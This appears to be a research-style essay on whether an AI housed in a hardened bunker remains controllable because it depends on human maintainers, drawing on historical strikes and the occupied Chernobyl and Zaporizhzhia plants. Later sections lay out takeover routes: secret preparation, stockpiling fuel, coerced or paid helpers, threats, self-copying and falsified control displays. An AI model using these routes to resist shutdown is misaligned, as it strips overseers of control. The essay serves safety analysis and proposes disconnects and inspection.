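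According to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike, 2,000 controllers who had not joined it worked alongside 900 military controllers and about 3,000 supervisors. This workforce was about a third the size of the old one.

Air traffic control kept running during the 1981 Patco strike because the government had prepared. AIN's *Control issues 25 years after Patco strike* (2006) reports that months of union activity before the strike gave officials time to move hundreds of military controllers to where they would be most useful. The government closed many quiet airport towers and sent their controllers to busier places. It also held aircraft at their gates to limit the number in the air to what the remaining staff could handle.

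An air traffic system can shrink in this way much more easily than a power grid. A plane on the ground is safe, and an airline that can fly four-fifths of its schedule keeps most of its business. The strikers had expected grounded flights to strengthen their position, but the government could choose which flights to delay.

Replacing them properly took far longer. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reports that 1,763 people in New York City applied for the jobs in the first five hours, and that the aviation agency planned to triple the number of new controllers it trained, from 1,800 a year. At 5,400 a year, training 11,400 replacements would take just over two years even if everyone passed.

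Nearly five years after the strike, there were still fewer controllers than before it. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) found that only 66 percent were fully qualified, against a goal of 75 percent. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found that the FAA was still about 700 controllers short of its goal of 18,300. The government was able to win without replacing the strikers' skills because it needed only enough people to run a reduced service and could tolerate the shortage for years.

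The strikers could not hold out that long without finding other work. A survey in GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) found that about 97 percent of the dismissed controllers had jobs, but most earned less than before, and 13 percent had lost their homes. Ninety-four percent were interested in going back.

### The Chernobyl shift, 2022

Russian troops occupied the closed nuclear plant at Chernobyl for 35 days from 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Plokhy describes the experience of the workers trapped there in *When a 12-Hour Shift Turned Into Three Weeks at Chernobyl*. More than 200 technical staff and guards were on the site, according to the environmental group Bellona (2022). The first of them left on 20 March, after about 25 days.

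The soldiers kept staff from leaving freely, but they weren't the only reason people stayed. Engineering News' *Half of Chernobyl nuclear facility staff relieved after some 600 hours* (2022) reports that 46 colleagues volunteered to take over. When the rest of the technical shift left the next day, thirteen people chose to remain, according to IAEA's *Update 28* (2022). Some of the volunteers must have known that they might be trapped too. Most of the 46 did not get out until after the Russians had withdrawn, when a boat brought 49 replacements along the Pripyat River. World Nuclear News' *Second staff rotation at Chernobyl* reports that the thirteen had by then been there since the first day.

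Chernobyl still stores spent fuel from its old reactors, though it no longer produces electricity. Staff have to monitor the cooling and radiation levels, keep the power on and respond to fires. If they had left that work to soldiers who did not know the site, they would have put themselves, their families and the surrounding region at risk.

The danger was probably less immediate than at a working plant. Chernobyl's last reactor had stopped in 2000, and its fuel had been cooling ever since. When the site lost outside power on 9 March, the IAEA judged that the water in the storage pool could carry away the heat without pumps. A short walkout might well have caused no accident, but the staff could not know how long it would last or what else would go wrong.

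The workers at Chernobyl also had little to withhold from the Russian army, which was using the site as a route towards Kyiv. The plant generated no electricity. A walkout would have hurt the people the workers wanted to protect more than it hurt the occupiers.

### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which relied on deliveries during its weeks on diesel power, has been under occupation since March 2022. That April, its staff were searched at checkpoints and needed approval for technical decisions, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine prepares to rotate Chernobyl staff*.

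Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, took over management of the Zaporizhzhia plant and pressed workers to sign new contracts. Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) cites Energoatom, the plant's Ukrainian operator, as saying that at least one worker who refused to cooperate with the occupiers died of a beating at a police station. Energoatom has also documented 14 employees in long-term detention, ten of them with prison sentences of five to 25 years. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, says the occupiers detained and abused at least 78 power plant employees.

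Many workers left instead. The plant had more than 11,000 employees before the war and about 4,500 by early 2024. They went a few at a time, which gave the occupier time to hire, retrain and reorganize. If several thousand had left on the same day in 2022, while some reactors were still generating electricity, the occupier would have found it much harder to cope.

Shutting down the reactors reduced the number of people needed. It also gave those who remained more time to deal with a fault. A reactor continues to produce heat after shutdown because its fuel is radioactive, and a common approximation for that heat is

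P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the reactor's thermal power when running, T is how long it ran and t is the time since it stopped, both in seconds. Each reactor at Zaporizhzhia was built for 3,000 MW of heat. If its fuel had been in use for three years, it would still produce about 30 MW an hour after shutdown, but only about half a megawatt after four years.

When the plant lost outside power in November 2026, the staff could therefore switch off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, which nobody could do with a newly stopped reactor. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the coolant was slowly warming but still within its normal limits, and that the staff would restart the pumps from time to time.

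The number of qualified people left is disputed. Energoatom says the plant had 159 licensed specialists, the only people allowed to operate its reactors directly, and now has 22. But *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (IAEA, 2025) reports that the agency's observers found at least three authorized people in each of the six control rooms. At five employees per post, filling those 18 posts day and night would take about 90 people, and 22 people could fill only four. If both counts are right, most of the operators must be people whom Energoatom does not recognize as licensed.

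The plant's managers have also been extending operators' authorizations to all six units, so that each can work on more units, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Operators used to have separate licences for units 1 to 4 and units 5 and 6. In another IAEA update, the plant said it had 800 vacancies and was using more contractors for maintenance than in the past.

In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown." Rosatom's head agreed that July, putting the operational staff at more than 1,000 (Prime, *На ЗАЭС работают более 1000 человек оперативного состава*, 2026). *Nuclear safety risk grows* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine said in October the plant was running short of both staff and diesel. Russia has a reason to overstate how well the plant is staffed, and Ukraine has a reason to understate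 it. The IAEA is better placed to judge, but security personnel have sometimes stopped its observers from talking openly with staff.

Maintenance has suffered more visibly. The IAEA said in September 2025 that annual maintenance of all the emergency diesel generators was late, reportedly because some spare parts took a long time to buy. Maintenance in general was less thorough than normal. Every generator still started on time in the tests that observers watched.

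The plant was short of power lines as well as staff. It had put off work on one of its main electrical connections until a backup line came back into service on 5 March 2026. Staff disconnected the main connection for essential maintenance the next day. IAEA (2026) quotes Grossi as saying that the lack of other power lines was limiting electrical maintenance.

The work has also become more dangerous. In July 2026 the IAEA condemned the reported killing of the plant's chief engineer (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026). Katola's *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (2026) counts three staff deaths in the IAEA's record between 29 October and 10 November, one of them alleged only by Russian officials. The plant had already told the IAEA in 2025 that it was hard to recruit staff so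 close to the front.

So far, Russia has kept the reactors safely shut down with a reduced workforce, but it has not restarted any of them. A restart would take more operators and maintenance, as well as reliable cooling water and power lines, which the plant lacks. The departures may therefore have helped prevent Russia from generating power there, although the war would probably have kept the reactors off anyway.

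### What decided each case

| | Northern Ireland | US controllers | Chernobyl | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the employer replace the workers? | Not in time | Enough for a reduced service | Only with other Chernobyl staff | Partly, over months and years |
| Could they act together? | Yes, with armed support | Yes, two-thirds walked out | Soldiers controlled the site | Very difficult under threat of arrest |
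| Whom would stopping harm? | The public and the government | Airlines, passengers and the strikers | The workers and the public | The workers and the public |
| How long could the plant coast? | Seconds after a serious fault | Grounded planes could wait safely | Probably weeks for the stored fuel | Hours or days between pump runs |
| What happened? | The Executive fell | The strikers lost their jobs | The staff kept working | The plant stayed shut down |

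Unity was not enough for the controllers, and being hard to replace was not enough for the Chernobyl staff. Timing connects most of these conditions. A refusal is likely to work if

C < R and C < W

where C is how long the employer can go without the work, R is how long it needs to replace the workers or force them back, and W is how long the workers can hold out.

During the 1974 strike in Northern Ireland, the province could cope for only days without the power station workers, and the Army could not learn to run the stations that quickly. When US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government could run a reduced service almost immediately because replacements were ready before the strike began. At Chernobyl, the workers were willing to withhold their work for only a very short time because they were concerned for the public.

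C also depends on which workers refuse. At the reference site, if the grid were down and the tanks were small, the generators would stop within three or four days of the fuel drivers refusing. If only the mechanics refused, two generators sharing the load would last 69 days on average. People maintaining a bunker full of computers would also have less reason than nuclear plant staff to fear for the public if they refused, unless lives depended on what the computers were running.

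Four famous cases can't show how often refusal works, because disputes that ended with a quiet concession, or with workers deciding not to refuse, attract much less attention.

### Who enforced the orders

In all these cases, the employer had people who could enforce its orders. Britain had soldiers and police, and the US government had courts and managers who could dismiss strikers. In Ukraine, Russian troops guarded the gates, and officials could put workers in prison. The guards and officials could also have refused, but enough of them obeyed.

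A sheltered AI would have no police force or army at first. It could lock doors or stop paying people, but it would need human helpers, or robots able to work outside the site, to arrest a mechanic who stayed at home. The two Ukrainian cases therefore probably overstate how easily the AI could force people to work. They are a better guide to what could happen if a government or an armed group took the AI's side.

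## Does needing maintainers leave humans in control of a sheltered AI?

A sheltered AI that couldn't arrest people might still replace the ones who refused, or frighten them into coming back. The argument that its need for maintainers leaves people in control therefore has four premises:

1. Without maintainers and deliveries, the site will fail within some time T.
2. People can identify the site and withhold help from it.
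3. The AI cannot replace that help within T.
4. The AI cannot do enough harm within T to make people give way.

The conclusion holds only if all four claims are true. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. They are not independent, though, because a shorter T leaves the AI less time to find mechanics or carry out a threat.

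The premise that the site will fail has the best support. Cut off from the grid, the ordinary version of the reference site would last about two weeks, a heavily stocked version six months at most, and a version with solar panels perhaps 20 months.

However, T is counted from the day help stops, and an AI could start preparing long before that. If T were two weeks and the AI secretly controlled the site for three months before anyone noticed, it would have about 15 weeks to find substitutes. It could also lengthen T by ordering more fuel.

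### Getting everyone to refuse

Officials would first have to know what they were dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research institute, ran four times. The players acted as senior US officials responding to a massive cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second half, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

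That week was part of the script, so it doesn't show how long identification would take in practice. But while officials were unsure, a sheltered AI would keep receiving fuel and parts. The players also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, which they thought the United States lacked. An AI in a single bunker would at least be easier to locate than the agents in the exercise, which were spreading through networks worldwide.

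Even after people identified the site, each supplier would have a reason to let others do the refusing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a similar problem in which people can help AI systems recover from failures. Helping only the systems that behave well takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people who skip the effort do better than those who make it. A fuel company that refused to supply the AI would likewise lose a sale, while its competitors would be just as safe. If 20 companies could deliver diesel and each independently had a 95 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

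Blocking the road to the facility would work better than persuading every supplier to refuse. It would be hard to smuggle 8,400 litres of diesel a day past a roadblock, though a helper might carry in a small part such as a fuel injector. The roadblock would depend on a government that opposed the AI. A government that saw the AI as an asset might escort the fuel tankers in.

Willing helpers already inside would be harder to stop. If ten maintainers at the heavily stocked site stayed with the AI because it paid them or because they believed in it, guards outside could not keep them from using the fuel and spares already there. The mechanics among them could probably keep the engines running until the fuel ran out, so people outside might have to wait the full six months.

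### Unskilled workers with an expert in their ear

Robots can't yet do all the repairs that a bunker needs, and forecasters disagree about how soon they will. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. To meet her standard, the machines would have to be able to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and go on multiplying if every human died, which is far more than a sheltered AI would have to do.

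In a June 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 percent (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He pointed to sidewalk delivery robots, which had seemed close to becoming widespread six years earlier but still weren't. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee thinks robot hands, reliability and repair costs are also serious obstacles.

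Much depends on how many robots the AI would need. Suppose factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, output doubled every year, and no robots wore out. The total number of robots would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. If the robots broke down every week, as Lee fears, many would be busy repairing the others.

Cotra then asked about an easier target, whether an AI population could survive on the work of a thousand unskilled people who wore head cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would not put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was imagining thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought that was too few people, because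 the jobs that need a person are spread around the world. For example, a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile.

That objection is weak for a single bunker, where all the work is in one place. The reference site would need about ten maintainers and some visiting specialists, as long as the outside economy still made diesel and spare parts. An AI that could guide untrained people could therefore staff one bunker long before it could run an economy.

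It is less clear how well the earpieces would work. Experts already guide repairs remotely on the International Space Station and at the South Pole, but the people there trained for months beforehand. An AI could probably talk a beginner through an oil change. Racking a circuit breaker or repairing a refrigeration system is more dangerous, and a mistake could destroy equipment that the site cannot replace. Lee also stressed tacit knowledge, the kind that workers have but nobody has written down, and the veteran mechanic at Cheyenne Mountain had plenty of it.

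Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She argued that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would become a serious concern. A sheltered AI that only has to keep one site running already needs fewer people than that.

Replacing the suppliers as well as the maintainers would be much harder. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) reports that most power plants regularly need new key equipment, and that a brief search found little precedent for keeping one going without modern supply chains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could eventually overcome its dependence on human suppliers by designing robots and managing the people who built the first ones. Those robots could then build more robots, factories and power stations. People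 would still have to help at the start, and the early growth would be relatively gradual, too slow for a sheltered AI with two weeks of fuel.

### Threats and people who need the same plant

The AI could pressure people to resume deliveries instead of replacing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a rogue AI could gain power while still depending on human labour, by influencing leaders, paying people or companies, or hacking critical infrastructure.

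The harm a sheltered AI could do would depend on what it could reach. Its computers affect the outside world mainly through the network, and people could cut the data cables long before the generators ran out of fuel. Cutting the cables would also stop the AI from placing orders or paying anyone, but it would not undo what the AI had already arranged elsewhere, such as software left running on other companies' machines. Many players in the RAND exercise feared that a rogue AI could fatally compromise the infrastructure they would need to respond.

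Giving in would not end the threat either. Once its tanks were full, the AI could repeat its demand, and people would have to hold out longer. They could limit this by delivering one day's fuel at a time while they protected whatever the AI had threatened. A short T would help them, provided the AI believed they would let the site fail.

The AI might not have to threaten anyone to prevent a shutdown if other people relied on the same power plant. At a crowded site like Cheyenne Mountain, cutting the power would also stop the ventilation and endanger anyone who could not get out. Evacuating the site first would avoid that danger, unless the AI controlled the doors.

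People far away might depend on the site too. If a hospital or bank ran its software there, switching the site off could do more damage than leaving it on for another week. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI in general: an organization can have legal authority and physical access and still struggle to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The 2025 battery fire at a South Korean government facility shows how much damage the sudden loss of one site can do.

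The same work suggests independent backup systems, people who still know how to do the job, and tested procedures for switching over. This is familiar for one data center, since many companies already keep copies of important services at a second site, but it would be much harder for a whole economy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that essential infrastructure could eventually depend so heavily on AI that removing it would risk collapse, and compares this to switching off the power grid.

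### Copies at other sites

Even if all four premises were true, cutting off supplies to one site would not stop an AI that had copied itself elsewhere. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An AI would need similar skills to spread, though it would also have to set up a lasting copy.

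Stopping an AI that had spread worldwide would be very difficult. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers shutting down the internet, releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 explosions, and even an ordinary windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold. A hardened facility would presumably be better protected.

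Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centers. These could still work against copies of an AI, because every copy needs computers, electricity and people to maintain both. But people would have to find all the sites, and most of the maintainers would be working for data centers whose owners wanted to keep them running. Withholding maintenance is therefore most useful when an AI is confined to one site. An AI with safe copies elsewhere might not even try to defend its bunker.

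### Would dependence prevent a takeover?

Some researchers see AI's need for human maintainers as a barrier to human extinction. In the 2025 RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon list four requirements for an AI to cause extinction (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, access to key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. The researchers argue that if a pandemic killed most people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI could reach isolated survivors.

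In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. He adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

Critics of the report reply that an AI could take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed around 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI in control of a society could keep people alive to maintain its machines and take as long as it liked to replace those workers. Cotra also thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. The RAND requirement is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could soon kill everyone and survive, but it is not much evidence about whether people would stay in charge.

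In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that can't recover from failures by themselves weaken as the human population shrinks, which keeps them from driving that population to zero. But this result doesn't guarantee that the survivors would control anything.

Lo and Zhao also ask whether depending on people would make AI systems more helpful. In their model, some copies of an AI spend effort helping people and others only multiply. Occasionally a shared failure hits all the copies, and people can choose to restore the ones that helped them.

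An invented example shows how this can reward helpfulness. In a normal year, helpful copies multiply by 1.2 and selfish copies by 2. One year in ten brings a shared failure, after which people restore all the helpful copies and none of the selfish ones. If a share f of the copies is helpful, the average yearly growth factor over many years is

G = (2 − 0.8f)^0.9 × f^0.1

If no copies are helpful, the first failure wipes out the whole line. If all of them are helpful, G is 1.18. Growth is fastest, at 1.48, when a quarter are helpful. But if the AI can restore more than about 22 percent of its selfish copies without people, growth is fastest with no helpful copies. In this example, the incentive to keep some copies helpful disappears long before the AI can do without people entirely.

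The model applies more to the wider AI industry than to a single AI in a bunker, which is not a population evolving over many generations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Governments rely on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did the work and automated weapons replaced soldiers, people could lose this influence without any AI seizing power.

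*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar case about sudden seizures of power. Coups have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop one. AI systems loyal to one leader could do those people's jobs. A leader who no longer needed human soldiers could also protect a sheltered AI's fuel supply against the wishes of almost everyone else.

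*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. That assumption is doubtful if the same process damages the economy, since AI needs factories, power stations and people to run them. A breakdown in the supply of parts could slow the automation that was reducing people's influence, but it would be a poor safeguard because it could also do people great harm.

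### Keeping the dependence on purpose

Whether a site can run without people depends partly on what its owners install. Cotra notes that AI might become capable of self-sufficiency while people still build and maintain the power plants. She expects AI companies to automate that work quickly, but the owners of a hardened facility could decide not to.

The simplest measure is a manual disconnect, a switch that a person opens by hand and that no motor or control system can close. A bunker would need one for the grid supply, one for the generators and one for the data cables, and people would have to be able to reach them with the blast doors shut. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes kill switches as democratic leverage. Manual disconnects would also work much faster than waiting for the fuel to run out. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for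 AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND (2025) advises AI developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

An enemy could also use a disconnect switch outside the armour, so a military command post might have to keep its switches inside and rely on the crew. A commercial data center in an old bunker has less reason to fear an attack and could put its switches at the gate.

A timer could do the same job without anyone having to notice a problem. The generators would stop unless a person turned a key on site every three days, or about 122 times a year. If people missed one turn in a thousand, the timer would cause an unnecessary shutdown about once every eight years. A loud warning several hours beforehand would make these shutdowns rarer.

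Owners could also keep a large fuel reserve without giving the AI control of it. The reference site might keep three days' diesel, about 25,000 litres, in tanks connected to the engines. A separate organization would hold the rest behind a hand-operated valve. The site could still run for six months if people agreed to release the fuel, but T would be only three days if they did not.

Keeping spare parts elsewhere would work in a similar way, but it would make the power supply somewhat less reliable. In a facility with two generators, if fetching parts added 12 hours to each repair, the average time before both were down at once would fall from 745 days to about 580.

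| Measure | What it would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manual disconnects | People could cut power and data within minutes | An enemy might reach them |
| Key and timer | The site would stop if people lost access | A missed turn causes a blackout |
| Fuel behind a hand valve | T falls from months to days | Someone must be there to open it |
| Spares in separate custody | The AI could not use up the stock alone | Repairs take longer |
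| Outside inspection | Others could notice preparations early | Inspectors need regular access |
| Backups for the site's users | Switching it off would do less harm | Spare capacity costs money |

Inspectors should measure things directly, since an AI that ran the site's controls could also falsify its displays. They could check the fuel level with a dipstick, count the spares and robots, and test each disconnect. A generator that breaks down about eight times a year does not need 60 repair kits, so inspectors should question an order that large.

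Lo and Zhao give another reason for checking physical stocks. In their model, when people judge behaviour imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour AI systems that only look compliant, or that evade control, over systems that really comply. Better inspection would make that less likely, but heavier penalties alone would not.

International rules could give inspectors a right to enter hardened facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications. Enforcing such an agreement would probably mean checking where large groups of computers are and what they run, and inspectors could check fuel, spares and disconnects on the same visits.

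None of this would help if the people who understood the plant had gone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, even before AI can replace them. A site could counter this by having its crew run the plant by hand for a few days each year, with the AI locked out of the controls. If the owners switched off the computers for one of those days, they would also find out whether their users' backups worked.
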